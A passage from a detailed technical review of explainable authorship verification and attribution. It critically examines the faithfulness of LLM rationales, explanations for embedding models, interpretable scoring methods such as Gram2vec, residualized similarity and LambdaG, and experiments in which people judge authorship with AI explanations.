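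*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. It compares the words models picked out when asked to explain themselves with words researchers identified from the models' attention or gradients (how strongly each word affects the output), and finds that the models' own choices were less faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that a plausible rationale deserves credit as a rationale, but that its plausibility doesn't show where the decision came from.

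Zeng and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong if it means that no rationale can be even partly faithful, but it is a reasonable warning against trusting an untested one. Average results don't show whether a particular rationale is faithful, and Mayne and colleagues say their measure may not be enough where a single failure is serious. A company that wants to discipline someone over the two complaints would learn more by removing the brackets, changing the subject and running its own model again.

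## Explaining embedding models after the decision

An embedding model only compares two lists of numbers. It produces no rationale to test, so any explanation in words has to come from a separate step.

### Why the numbers mean nothing on their own

Developers train an embedding model on texts by known authors so that texts by the same person get similar lists of numbers and texts by different people get dissimilar ones. The training depends only on how similar the lists are, so no single number has to correspond to a particular writing habit.

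The toy system that counts commas and semicolons gave two texts the lists (4, 1) and (1, 4), with a similarity of 8/17. If a developer rotates both lists by 45 degrees, they become (2.12, 3.54) and (−2.12, 3.54), and the similarity is still 8/17. The same holds for any rotation $Q$ and any two lists $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(Qu,Qv)=\cos(u,v)$$

The rotated system gives the same verdict on every pair, but none of its numbers is still a count of commas. With an embedding, a developer can still split the score into one contribution per number and accurately report that the 41st contributed most, but that would not help a reviewer.

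### Describing the nearest cluster

Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, describe regions of the embedding space instead of single numbers. They assume the model places similar styles close together, so a description of the known texts in a region should also fit a new text that falls in that region. They tried this on LUAR and on a version of LUAR they trained further. Although they call the task attribution, both models score pairs of texts, as a verifier does.

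The researchers started with 15,822 posts by 4,142 authors from five online sources, on subjects from board games to physics. They averaged the embeddings of each author's posts to get one point per author, grouped nearby points with a clustering algorithm, and took the centre of each cluster. Llama-3-8B then listed the style attributes of every post, and GPT-3.5 shortened the lists. After the researchers merged near-duplicates, 1,470 features remained, from "passive voice" to "mathematical equations".

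A cluster's description consists of the features that are unusually common in it. If 30% of a cluster's posts contain rhetorical questions, compared with 10% of all posts, that feature gets a ratio of 3. A feature that is equally common in every cluster gets a ratio of 1, which helps avoid describing every cluster as informal.

To explain a new text, the system embeds it, finds the nearest cluster centres and reports their features. The description therefore comes entirely from other people's writing. When the model attributes two texts to one author, the system merges the descriptions of the clusters nearest to each text. This step does not distinguish habits that both texts show from habits that only one shows.

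The researchers' automatic test asks whether the cluster centres preserve the model's judgements. They replaced each text's embedding $f(d)$ with its similarities to the centres $p_1,\dots,p_k$,

$$t(d)=\big(\cos(f(d),p_1),\dots,\cos(f(d),p_k)\big)$$

and scored pairs by comparing these new lists. The table gives the correlation between the new scores and the model's own, where 1 is perfect agreement.

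| Points used in place of the cluster centres | LUAR | LUAR with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 18 style features from the literature (xSLUE) | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 57 style features from a language model (LISA) | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| None (the cluster centres themselves) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The clusters do much better than the alternatives, but some of the advantage could come from having more points, since Alshomary and colleagues note that adding clusters improves performance by itself. A correlation of 0.79 also leaves about 38% of the variation in the model's scores unexplained. With the further-trained model, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common rose from 2% to 6%.

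More importantly, the correlation of 0.79 doesn't measure whether the descriptions fit their clusters. Shuffling the descriptions so that every cluster had another cluster's features would not change it.

Three people tested the descriptions by rating how well their features fit 40 new documents, on a scale from 1 (does not apply) to 3 (applies often). Features from the nearest cluster averaged 2.41, and those from the least similar cluster averaged 2.10. The nearest cluster's features had the higher average for 72% of the documents. So the right description usually fits better than a wrong one, but the wrong one often fits too, and a reviewer who sees only one description can't tell which they have.

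Llama-3-8B may also list different features if prompted again. The researchers checked this by prompting it repeatedly and found that the running average of its answers settled after about 20 rounds. But a running average settles almost regardless of the answers, because the twentieth answer has a weight of only one-twentieth. The actual system uses a single round, so it doesn't average its answers at all.

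The descriptions can hardly mention topic, because the prompt asks only about writing style. Yet the researchers found that distances between authors in the embedding space correlated fairly strongly with differences in their topics, and only somewhat more strongly with differences in style. A verdict could therefore be based partly on two people both writing about board games, while the explanation describes their friendly tone. The researchers acknowledge that they did not evaluate faithfulness.

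### A map for the user to explore

*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ready-made description with an interactive tool for attribution tasks in which a model picks the author of some texts from three candidates. The tool maps the embedding space in two dimensions, showing the unknown author and the three candidates among other writers. When the user zooms in on a region, GPT-4o describes the style shared by up to ten authors there, and Gram2vec, which counts grammatical features, adds the region's most frequent ones. The user can then pick a feature and see every matching passage highlighted in the texts of the unknown author and the candidates.

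In the researchers' example, the unknown author and the third candidate are close together on the map, and the other two candidates are far away. Zooming in produces a list of shared habits that includes exclamations, expressions of uncertainty and direct address to the reader. The highlighting marks more of these in the texts of the unknown author and the third candidate than in those of the other two candidates.

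But the unknown author and the third candidate also discuss the same obscure subject. The unknown author warns that the programming language Python doesn't guarantee the order of its ordinary dictionaries, and the third candidate recommends an ordered dictionary instead. The texts printed for the other two candidates don't mention Python. The embedding model's developers designed it to capture style rather than subject, so the shared subject may not have affected the result. Users can't find out from IXAM, because it prompts GPT-4o only for features of writing style.

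The map can mislead because a flat picture can't reproduce all the distances in a space with hundreds of dimensions. For example, if four authors are all equally unlike one another, no one can place four points on a sheet of paper so that every pair is the same distance apart. The mapping method, t-SNE, has to distort some distances, so a user who zooms in on a tight group may be looking at authors who are not especially close in the original space. Printing the original similarities next to the map would let the user check for this.

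A cluster or region may also fit the author badly. The study sampled 10,000 Reddit authors and kept only the 2,252 whom the clustering algorithm placed in a cluster, so more than three-quarters belonged to none. A new author is probably about as likely to fall outside every cluster, but the older method still assigns them the nearest cluster's description.

The researchers print such descriptions for the same four authors, and all four describe the author's style as informal or conversational. One candidate's description quotes emotional outbursts that appear nowhere in his printed texts and presumably come from other people in the cluster. IXAM makes such mistakes easier to notice because the user can ask for the matching passages. However, the researchers instruct GPT-4o to find what the authors in a region share, without comparing them with the rest of Reddit, so it may list habits that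 most users have.

Using GPT-4o to search for passages adds another source of error. Its prompt requires exact phrases, or an empty list if nothing matches, so a program could check that each phrase is in the text, but not whether "I think" expresses uncertainty or politeness, or whether GPT-4o missed half the examples in one candidate's texts. Software finds the passages for the Gram2vec features, so those searches are reproducible, but some of the features, such as a punctuation mark followed by a proper noun, are hard to recognise as anyone's habit.

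Alshomary and colleagues admit that IXAM's explanations might be unfaithful, and they propose an editing test like those in the previous section. The test would take little compute, since it only requires running the embedding model on the edited text and recomputing the similarities. A later section reports how people judged authorship with IXAM and with the older descriptions.

### What literary scholars could learn from existing methods

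An older approach colours the words in a text according to their attention weights. Many networks compute these weights to control how much each word contributes to the representation of the whole text. *Explainable Authorship Verification in Social Media via Attention-based Similarity Learning* (Boenninghoff, Hessler and colleagues, 2019) brought this idea to verification. People already disputed at the time whether attention weights explain a network's decisions, and the paper's reference list includes *Attention is not Explanation*. If a display highlights "landlord" in both of the angry texts from the first section, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the network treated the word as a shared subject or as a habit of vocabulary. A large weight also doesn't show that the verdict would change without the word.

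Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications*, call coloured displays of this sort incomplete because the reader has to work out the reason. They tried three other methods, intended for literary scholars, on medieval Latin by five authors, including Dante and Boccaccio. They assessed the methods themselves, and no literary scholars took part.

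The researchers first ranked features using a simple system that verifies authorship from short runs of characters. It measures how much two texts differ in the frequency of each run, multiplies each difference by a weight, and adds the results. The run "ae" had by far the strongest weight, so a large difference in its use counted heavily towards "different authors". The researchers connect this with a change in medieval Latin, when writers began to spell "ae" as "e". A scholar could then ask, for instance, whether the spelling was the author's own or the choice of a copyist or modern editor. If it wasn't the author's, it would be as misleading as the doubled quotation marks in the Fanfiction collection.

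Setzu and colleagues tested the ranking by deleting features from the system one at a time. The system became useless after very few deletions in ranked order, but only after many more in random order. This is good evidence that the system uses the top features. However, its sum starts at +2.29 in favour of a single author, so once the strongest opposing features are gone, the remaining ones may be unable to bring it below zero, even if they carry useful information.

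The ranking worked much less well on individual pairs. The researchers examined the five highest and five lowest weights for four pairs and found that many of the features were absent and the rest pointed in no consistent direction. Some weights were baffling because they made a *larger* difference between two texts count as evidence that one author wrote both. The researchers conclude that a scholar needs access to the whole feature set.

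For a neural network that had learned to attribute texts to the five authors, they used probing instead. A probe is a very simple model trained to predict a property of a text from the network's internal numbers. If it succeeds, the numbers must contain information about that property. The probes achieved these F1 scores.

| Property | Possible answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or other genre | 2 | 0.98 |
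| Presence of a particular sequence of word classes | 2 | 0.84–0.90 |
| Presence of a particular pattern of long and short syllables | 2 | 0.60–0.67 |
| Group with similar use of function words | 6 | 0.62 |
| Group with similar word lengths | 6 | 0.49 |

The score of 0.49 for word lengths may well be a better result than 0.60 on a question with two answers, because guessing among six groups of similar size would score about 0.17. Setzu and colleagues instead interpret the low score as an apparent lack of information about word lengths.

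They treat the genre result as a warning that the network may use genre to recognise authors, which is reasonable but not the only possibility. Only Dante and Boccaccio have texts in both genres, so identifying any of the other three authors also identifies the genre. The network could have recognised the author by style, and the probe could then have predicted the genre from the author.

The third method finds the training texts most similar to the one being judged. The researchers applied it to a system that decides whether Dante wrote a text, using a letter about the Crusades by Pier della Vigna. The closest training text by Dante was a letter about his exile, and the closest by someone else was a letter by Boccaccio about his time in Naples. The researchers read the letters closely and noticed that the Crusades letter and Boccaccio's both often mention religious orders and political relations,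 which is another sign that the system may rely on subject matter. A scholar is well placed to spot this resemblance, but the system doesn't point it out, and another scholar could find a different one.

Setzu and colleagues judge all three methods "still largely insufficient", even in combination. They suggest short prose explanations because scholars are most used to them. They are probably right about what scholars want, but prose has the problems that the previous sections describe.

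### Finding the layer where authorship emerges

A probe shows that a network's numbers contain some information. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence against concluding from this that the network uses the information. Setzu and colleagues draw that conclusion when they write that probing shows which features a model leverages.

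They compared networks that had the same starting point, the same training texts and the same training objective, but compared passages in different ways. One averages the numbers for all the words in a passage and compares the averages. Another, called late interaction, keeps a separate list $h_i$ for each word or piece of a word, finds the best match for each one in the other passage, and adds up the similarities:

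$$s(a,p)=\sum_i \max_j \cos(h_i^a,h_j^p)$$

When the task was to retrieve other academic passages by the same team of authors, late interaction found 48.5% of the right passages in its top 20 results and averaging found 12.1%. Yet probes could recover word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words equally well from both methods and from a network never trained on authorship. That network hadn't learned to use these features to identify authors, so a successful probe doesn't show that a verdict depends on the feature.

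To find out where the networks use information about authorship, the researchers ran a network on a passage by a different author, replaced the internal values at one layer with those from a same-author passage, and checked whether the network then ranked the passages correctly. The replacement worked reliably from layer 10 of 23 with averaging, but only from layer 15 or 16 with late interaction.

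This suggests that averaging makes the network settle on an author's style earlier, which the researchers also predict from the mathematics of training. The exact layers are hard to interpret, though. If the replacement covered everything at a layer, as their description implies, the later layers of a late-interaction network would compute what they compute for the same-author passage, and the ranking should be correct whichever layer was replaced. The experiment also used only 148 sets of passages and one underlying network.

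Findings such as "authorship becomes usable at layer 16" describe a network's design and would be the same for every pair it judges, so they don't give a reviewer an explanation of a particular decision.

 

The late-interaction formula looks more promising, because its score is a sum of matches that a program could list. A reviewer could then see which word in one text the network had paired with each word in the other. But each word's numbers also reflect its context, so a match between two uses of "but" might come from the subject of the surrounding sentences. The researchers also excluded punctuation from the matching, so the list would show no punctuation matches.

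### Separate encoders for style and content

EAVAE, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, does produce an explanation for each pair of texts. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the system separate encoders for style and content to keep topic from influencing attribution. Each encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, and a language model must reconstruct the original text from the two lists. The same language model also takes the style lists of two texts and outputs a decision on whether they have the same author, along with an explanation.

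The training pairs were deliberately difficult. Some had the same author but different topics, and others had different authors but similar topics. Another language model, QwQ-32B, was given the correct labels and wrote the explanations for these pairs, so EAVAE, like InstructAV, learned from explanations written with the answer already known.

The design improves attribution. On a test covering five kinds of online writing, EAVAE put the right author in its top eight for 72.2% of texts, compared with 58.3% with a single encoder and 65.4% when the system learned to give labels without explanations. Learning to explain therefore seems to improve the style lists, but this doesn't establish that the explanations are true or faithful. The system attributes texts by the cosine similarity of their style lists and doesn't use the written explanation. The required format also puts the language model's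 own verdict before its reasons.

The researchers print only one explanation, which concerns two recipe reviews by the same person. It cites informal expressions, a habit of suggesting changes to the recipe, and a note at the end of both reviews that begins "Made for". These notes look like labels for events on a recipe website, so they may be weak evidence of a single author.

The same explanation mentions chicken, beans and lemon juice. According to the printed prompt, the language model receives only the two style lists, which are supposed to leave out content. Either the style lists still contain the ingredients, or something with access to the reviews wrote the explanation. The first is quite possible, because the training objective has no term that specifically penalises content in the style lists. A reviewer could check the quoted phrases against the reviews, but couldn't assume that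 topic had no influence on the score. Man and colleagues did not test the explanations with people or for faithfulness, and they call for more work on the explanations' fidelity.

Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, also translate a style embedding into words, without using a cluster of other authors. They instructed a language model to write texts with features drawn from a list of 1,010, then trained a decoder to recover those instructions from each text's embedding. They can check the decoder's description against the instructions that produced the text, whereas the cluster descriptions and EAVAE's explanations have no known right answer to check against. Each description covers only one text, so a reviewer would still have to work out which of the listed features brought two texts above the threshold.

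## Building the explanation into the decision

The methods in the previous section mostly describe a decision that an embedding model has already made. A developer can instead calculate the score from features that people can read, so that the calculation itself is the explanation. Such systems are usually less accurate than neural ones, so the question is how much accuracy a developer can recover without losing the explanation.

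### A score made of grammatical counts

Gram2vec, which IXAM uses to list grammatical features, can also score a pair of texts. *Gram2Vec* (Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow, 2024) describes 680 features in nine groups. Nearly half of the features are pairs of neighbouring word classes, such as an adjective followed by a proper noun. The rest are letters, punctuation marks, emojis, function words, single word classes, word forms, grammatical roles, and ten constructions such as the passive.

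The program counts each feature and divides by the total for its group. The value for commas is therefore their share of a text's punctuation marks, and one comma with one full stop gives the same 0.5 as 20 commas among 40 marks. It then standardises each value $x$ against a background collection of texts in which the feature has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

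A positive $z$ means the writer uses the feature more than the average writer in that collection. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of their lists of $z$ values, and each feature contributes one term to it. Here is a made-up case with only three features.

| Feature | $z$ in text 1 | $z$ in text 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 2 | 1 | +0.33 |
| Passive clauses | 1 | −1 | −0.17 |
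| The word "when" | −1 | −2 | +0.33 |

The similarity is 0.5. Both writers avoid "when", and this counts as much as their shared heavy use of commas. Standardising also means that oddities like the doubled quotation marks in the Fanfiction collection contribute little if every background text has them, because they are then average.

That only works if the background resembles the disputed texts. In one of the paper's examples, two people's text messages both score above average for interjections such as "oh", at 2.20 and 0.66, because the background also contains essays. Against such a background, any two people's text messages will look somewhat alike.

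The counts are also less objective than they seem, because they depend on which words a parser, software that labels the grammar of a sentence, labels as conjunctions. The first of the two writers scores 6.72 for a coordinating conjunction followed by a subordinating one, based on one "but why" and one "But with". Many linguists would call that "with" a preposition. Anyone who runs the same parser will get the same count, but if linguists can dispute it, the feature isn't traceable in the way comma frequency is.

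### Adding a neural correction

Residualized similarity, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the Gram2vec similarity and has a neural network correct it. Let $s$ be the similarity, and let $y$ be 1 if the two texts have the same author and −1 if they don't. The network learns to predict the error, or residual,

$$r=y-s$$

For a same-author pair with a similarity of 0.2, the target is 0.8. For a different-author pair with the same similarity, it is −1.2. On a new pair, where nobody knows $y$, the network outputs an estimate $\hat r$, and the system compares the sum with the threshold:

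$$\text{final score}=s+\hat r$$

The system can explain $s$ feature by feature, but it can't explain the correction $\hat r$, which is a single number from a fine-tuned embedding model such as LUAR. If LUAR raises the score because both texts complain about a landlord, the reviewer sees only that the correction was, say, +0.4.

The researchers trained the system on 50,000 pairs from each of four collections and tested it on 10,000 more from each. For Pikabu, a Russian website, they used a Russian version of the LUAR network. The table gives the AUC.

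| Collection | Gram2vec | LUAR alone | Gram2vec corrected by LUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fanfiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Pikabu comments | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Zeng and colleagues' method closes most of the performance gap between Gram2vec and LUAR, and they conclude that it can match the best verifiers. But on Reddit it ranks a different-author pair above a same-author pair 20% of the time, compared with 16% for LUAR alone. With 10,000 test pairs, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. They report significance tests only for the improvement over Gram2vec.

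They also tried six other neural models on the English collections and saw "no clear pattern" in whether the combination did better or worse, but their results seem to show one. Across all 22 comparisons, the combination scores lower than the neural model alone in 17, higher in four and the same in one. The losses are never more than five points, and this small drop in accuracy may be acceptable if the explanation is useful.

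The correction is much less useful on unfamiliar kinds of text. When the researchers trained it on Reddit and tested it on Fanfiction, the AUC was 0.71, only 0.02 above Gram2vec alone. On Pikabu, the same model scored 0.62, below Gram2vec's 0.65. An office whose documents differ from the training data might do nearly as well with Gram2vec's counts alone, and could then explain the whole score.

### A confidence figure that is hard to fail

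A reviewer also needs to know how much of a particular verdict the counts account for. Zeng and colleagues propose a figure called interpretability confidence, which despite its name is not the chance that the verdict is right. It measures Gram2vec's contribution as the distance of $s$ from the worst possible score for the verdict. For "same author" that is −1, so the formula is

$$\frac{1+s}{1+s+|\hat r|}$$

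and for "different authors" it is

$$\frac{1-s}{1-s+|\hat r|}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0, the similarity is 0 and the correction is 0.5. The verdict is "same author" and the formula gives 1/1.5, or 0.67, even though the counts favoured neither verdict and the correction decided the case. If the similarity is −0.3 and the correction is 0.6, the formula still gives 0.54, even though the counts indicated different authors and the network reversed that verdict.

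This happens because the formula treats a similarity of 0 as a full point in favour of whichever verdict the system reaches. The network's design also keeps the correction between −1 and 1. The figure can therefore fall below 0.5 only if $s$ is negative when the verdict is "same author", or positive when the verdict is "different authors".

On Reddit, the figure averaged 0.65 and was above 0.5 for most pairs, but this distribution provides very little information about how much the counts explain. The researchers take it as a sign that the system keeps a useful amount of interpretability. However, a readable part that always returned 0 would never score below 0.5, and with a constant correction of 0.54 it would score 0.65.

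The researchers illustrate the method with two pairs of Fanfiction passages and a threshold of 0.5. The first pair, by different authors, has a similarity of 0.09 and a correction of 0.29. The final score of 0.38 is below the threshold, so the verdict is right. The second pair, by the same author, has a similarity of only 0.20, which would have given the wrong verdict, but a correction of 0.82 raises the score to 1.02.

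Measuring the similarity from the threshold gives a clearer account of both pairs, and of the two invented cases.

| Case | Similarity minus threshold | Correction | Final score minus threshold | Interpretability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Fanfiction pair | −0.41 | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.76 |
| Second Fanfiction pair | −0.30 | +0.82 | +0.52 | 0.59 |
| Invented, similarity 0 | 0.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0.67 |
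| Invented, similarity −0.3 | −0.30 | +0.60 | +0.30 | 0.54 |

In the first pair, the counts produced the right verdict and the network's correction favoured the wrong one. A reviewer would want to know about that disagreement, but the confidence figure ignores the correction's direction and would also be 0.76 if the correction were −0.29. In the other three cases, the counts were neutral or opposed to the verdict, yet all three still score above 0.5.

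The results also depend on the threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5 for the case study because it seemed to represent a moderately strong similarity. At a threshold of 0, the first pair would wrongly become "same author", yet its interpretability confidence would rise to 0.79. The second pair would no longer be a reversal, because Gram2vec alone would have labeled it "same author".

Zeng and colleagues defend using the counts to explain reversed verdicts. They list five features of the second pair, including a lack of commas and frequent passives, and argue that these similarities "in fact contributed to the final prediction". This is arithmetically true, since each one raised $s$. The similarities are also present in the texts and may interest a reviewer. But all 680 features together, including those five, left the pair below the threshold, so anyone who takes the five as the reason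 for the "same author" verdict is misled about what decided the case.

The way the researchers choose the five features makes this more likely. For a "same author" verdict they rank features by

$$|z_1|+|z_2|-|z_1-z_2|$$

which is twice the smaller of the two values when both have the same sign, and zero otherwise. Contrary evidence can never make the list. Two of the five places also go to the passive construction and the passive subject, which are practically the same observation.

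To explain a "different authors" decision, the paper ranks features by $|z_1-z_2|$. The word "further" ranks first for the first pair, with values of −0.1 and 5.3. But a feature's effect on the cosine depends on the product of its values, and "further" has the smallest product of the five listed features. The word also doesn't appear in the printed passage, perhaps because the paper prints only part of the text. It would be better to show each feature's exact share of the similarity, which Gram2vec makes it possible to calculate.

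### When the correction cancels the counts

Adding up two parts gives the impression that each has its own influence on the result. However, the training target gives the network a reason to undo whatever the counts do. If it predicted every residual perfectly, the final score would be

$$s+(y-s)=y$$

and the similarity would drop out. Suppose someone edits the commas in a same-author pair so that the similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A perfect network would lower its correction from 0.8 to 0.5, and the score would stay at 1. The reviewer would see a larger contribution from commas, although editing them had changed nothing.

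A real network is far from perfect, so the counts probably keep some influence. But it is well placed to cancel them, because it receives the Gram2vec features as well as the texts. Removing the features lowered its AUC from 0.80 to 0.73 on Reddit and from 0.87 to 0.74 on Fanfiction. Zeng and colleagues don't report how the final score changes when someone edits a feature, a test that would show how much influence the counts have.

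The researchers replaced the whole readable part, Gram2vec, with ELFEN, a feature set that includes readability scores and the emotional associations of words. By itself, ELFEN was worse than Gram2vec on Reddit (AUC 0.59 against 0.63) and Fanfiction (0.66 against 0.69). After correction, the two systems scored the same on Reddit and Amazon and within 0.01 of each other on Fanfiction. The researchers regard this as a success because the technique works with different features. The result would also be expected if the network largely determined the verdicts. Two equally accurate systems could show a reviewer quite different reasons for the same verdict, such as passives in one and emotional vocabulary in the other.

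A plain weighted combination of the two similarities would avoid the problem, because neither part is trained to offset the other. Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow tried this on attribution with texts from several genres. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, the error rate was 27.6% for Gram2vec, 15.5% for LUAR and 15.1% for the combination. The counts added little accuracy, but a change in them would always change the score. LUAR's share of the score would still be unexplained.

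### Readable names for values that nobody can count

LISA uses neural models at the start of the process. Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, had GPT-3 describe the style of 10,000 Reddit posts in response to 93 prompts, then rewrite the descriptions as short sentences such as "The author is using a casual tone". They trained a smaller model to judge how well such a sentence fits a text, and kept 768 sentences. LISA scores a text from 0 to 1 on each one.

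If the system then gives each sentence a single weight, it can report each sentence's contribution to the distance between two texts as exactly as Gram2vec can. A reviewer can check a comma count by recounting the commas, but can't check a score of 0.97 for "The author is ungenerous" that way.

Even the sentences that describe countable things are unreliable. LISA gave a post in capital letters the full score of 1.00 for "The author uses two exclamation marks", although the post has no exclamation marks. It had apparently learned to associate the sentence with an excited tone. When Patel and colleagues inspected 2,000 of the highest-scoring attributes, they found errors of this type in 6% of cases. In another 10%, the text lacked the attribute or showed the opposite.

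They also compared the smaller model's scores with human judgements. The correlation averaged 0.34, but ranged from 0.79 for sentiment in Yelp reviews to 0.08 and 0.02 in two tests of incorrect grammar, which is among the first things a forensic linguist would look for. The researchers say that the annotations "cannot be fully relied on yet" and expect better language models to improve them. A 2026 model would surely make fewer mistakes about exclamation marks, but whether a writer is "ungenerous" would still be a matter of opinion.

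LISA doesn't seem to gain any accuracy in return. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) tested it alongside simpler features in *STEB*, a benchmark of 96 datasets. On fixed lists of text pairs, many of them for authorship verification, LISA's average AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.64 for weighted counts of short sequences of characters, words or word classes, 0.61 for function words, and 0.72 or 0.73 for LUAR, depending on the version. On verification pairs with no shared subject matter, LISA scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

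### Readable features without a correction

The *STEB* results suggest that the accuracy gap remains in 2026, at least for general-purpose feature sets. Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that features chosen for a particular dataset would probably do better.

A method called LambdaG comes much closer to the neural systems. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, which they revised in April 2026, replace most content words with their word class, so that "the boiler" becomes "the NOUN". What remains is grammar and punctuation. From the known author's texts they build a model $G_A$ that gives the probability of each word or mark, depending on up to nine before it in the sentence. They build 100 comparison models $G_j$ from random samples of other people's sentences. Each token $t$ in the disputed text, meaning a word, mark or word class, then contributes

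$$\lambda(t)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\log\frac{P(t\mid\text{preceding tokens};G_A)}{P(t\mid\text{preceding tokens};G_j)}$$

and the score is the sum of the contributions.

Suppose the known author's model gives a comma after "however" a probability of 0.6, while every comparison model gives it 0.3. The comma contributes $\log 2$, or +0.69. A semicolon with a probability of 0.01 in the author's model and 0.04 in the others contributes −1.39. A habit therefore counts for more if it is unusual among other writers. CAVE's labels lack this correction for common habits. A display can highlight the tokens with the largest contributions, and the contributions of all the tokens together account for the whole score.

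Nini and colleagues compared LambdaG with seven other methods on 12 collections and found that it was the most accurate on seven of the collections. Compared with the version of LUAR that they fine-tuned on the original texts, LambdaG was more accurate on eight collections and less accurate on four. The table shows some of the accuracies.

| Collection | LambdaG | Fine-tuned LUAR |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 0.906 | 0.719 |
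| Forum posts, with different topics in each pair | 0.873 | 0.614 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.921 | 0.876 |
| Film reviews | 0.796 | 0.827 |
| News articles | 0.705 | 0.812 |

LUAR's big lead on news may be partly due to topic, since Malik and Awan found that a journalist's regular subject can be enough to identify them. Its poor result on the forum posts, where topic doesn't help, fits that explanation.

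This is the best evidence so far that a verifier can explain its whole score and still compete with neural models, but it doesn't show that the gap has closed. The collections were too small to train a neural network from scratch, and some were tiny, with only 96 test cases for the Enron emails. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LUAR on 50,000 pairs at a time, and with that much data it might well outperform explainable verifiers again. The two teams' Amazon results also come from different sets of pairs, so they don't show that LambdaG beats Gram2vec with a correction.

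LambdaG's contributions are harder to check than a comma count. A reviewer can see that the comma after "however" raised the score and can look for the same habit in the author's other texts. But reproducing the figure of 0.69 requires software, and the score varies slightly from run to run because of the random samples.

The raw total is also misleading because it greatly exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Nini and colleagues measure this with a score that is 1 for uninformative evidence and higher for misleading evidence. The raw totals scored between 1.6 and 18. After they rescaled the totals using practice pairs with known authors, all 12 collections scored below 1.

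Finally, the method needs a suitable set of texts by other people. Using one collection of reviews as the background for another made little difference, but using academic papers as the background for chat messages cut accuracy by about 0.27. A university official with a disputed essay would therefore need to collect essays by other students on similar courses before the highlighted words meant much.

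## Experiments with people judging authorship

LambdaG can show a reviewer how much each comma added to a score, but this helps only if the reviewer then makes better decisions. Researchers have rarely checked that for any kind of explanation. Three experiments have asked people to judge authorship with an AI system's explanations in front of them. All three tested attribution, with two or three candidate authors. (CAVE's annotators rated explanations, but they didn't have to decide who wrote anything.)

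### Two candidates and a mystery post

Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Author?*, ran the largest of the three experiments. They hired 95 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants. Each person saw a "mystery post" and a writing sample from each of two candidates, one of whom had written the post.

In each of ten trials, participants first chose an author without help and marked the stylistic cues they had used. They then saw the AI's choice and could change their answer. The AI was right in five trials and wrong in five. Participants answered twice because a final answer that matches the AI's doesn't show whether the person followed the AI or already agreed with it.

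The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw only the AI's prediction. Another also saw a rationale that compared the post's style with each candidate's. A third group saw the prediction with two rewrites of the post, one in each candidate's style, and the last group saw both the rationale and the rewrites.

Suppose the post is "tbh the update broke everything, no idea why they shipped it". Candidate A writes similarly, and Candidate B writes formally. A rewrite in A's style might only change "no idea" to "dunno", while one in B's style might read "The update has caused serious problems, and the reasons for its release are unclear". The participant is supposed to notice that A's version needed fewer changes and choose A.

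The texts came from a collection for detecting where the author changes within a document. The researchers looked for three consecutive paragraphs in which two adjacent ones had the same author, and used one of those two as the mystery post. All three paragraphs therefore shared a topic, so topic alone could not reveal the author. But adjacent paragraphs by one person may also continue the same thought, which could identify the author regardless of style.

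Bao and colleagues used a style embedding model to check the task's difficulty. The mystery post had an average similarity of 0.488 to Candidate A's sample and 0.475 to Candidate B's, which they take to mean that either author was about equally hard to identify. However, if each candidate was the true author about half the time, these averages would be nearly equal even if the true author's sample was always much closer. It probably was closer, because the two candidates' samples had an average similarity of only 0.357 to each other. If that is typical of different authors, the true author's sample must have had an average similarity of about 0.61 to the mystery post for the overall average to reach 0.48.

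### Where the AI's advice came from

Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open-weight language model, compared the mystery post with one candidate at a time and wrote the rationales using PromptAV, the prompt with eight headings. To produce the rewrites, Llama 3 8B described a candidate's sample under the same eight headings, then rewrote the post to fit that description without changing the facts.

Qwen then chose an author twice, once with the rationales in its prompt and once with the rewrites. The researchers kept only trials where the two choices agreed, so that all four groups could see the same prediction. Whenever the AI was wrong, therefore, Qwen had made the same wrong choice with both kinds of explanation. In real use, the rationales and rewrites would sometimes support different authors, and that conflict might warn a reviewer to be careful. Judging by Qwen's choices, participants who saw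 both never got this warning, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm of showing both.

The AI was also much worse than it had to be.

| How Qwen2.5-14B chose an author | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asked directly | 91.6% |
| With PromptAV rationales | 56.7% |
| With PromptAV and rewrites | 66.7% |

Bao and colleagues tested six models, and all were more accurate when asked directly than when they worked from PromptAV rationales. The researchers accepted the lower accuracy because direct answers come with no reasons to show people. Among the methods that give reasons, they chose PromptAV because adding the rewrites never turned a right answer into a wrong one. A larger version of Qwen reached 78.3% accuracy with the rationales and 88.3% with the rewrites added.

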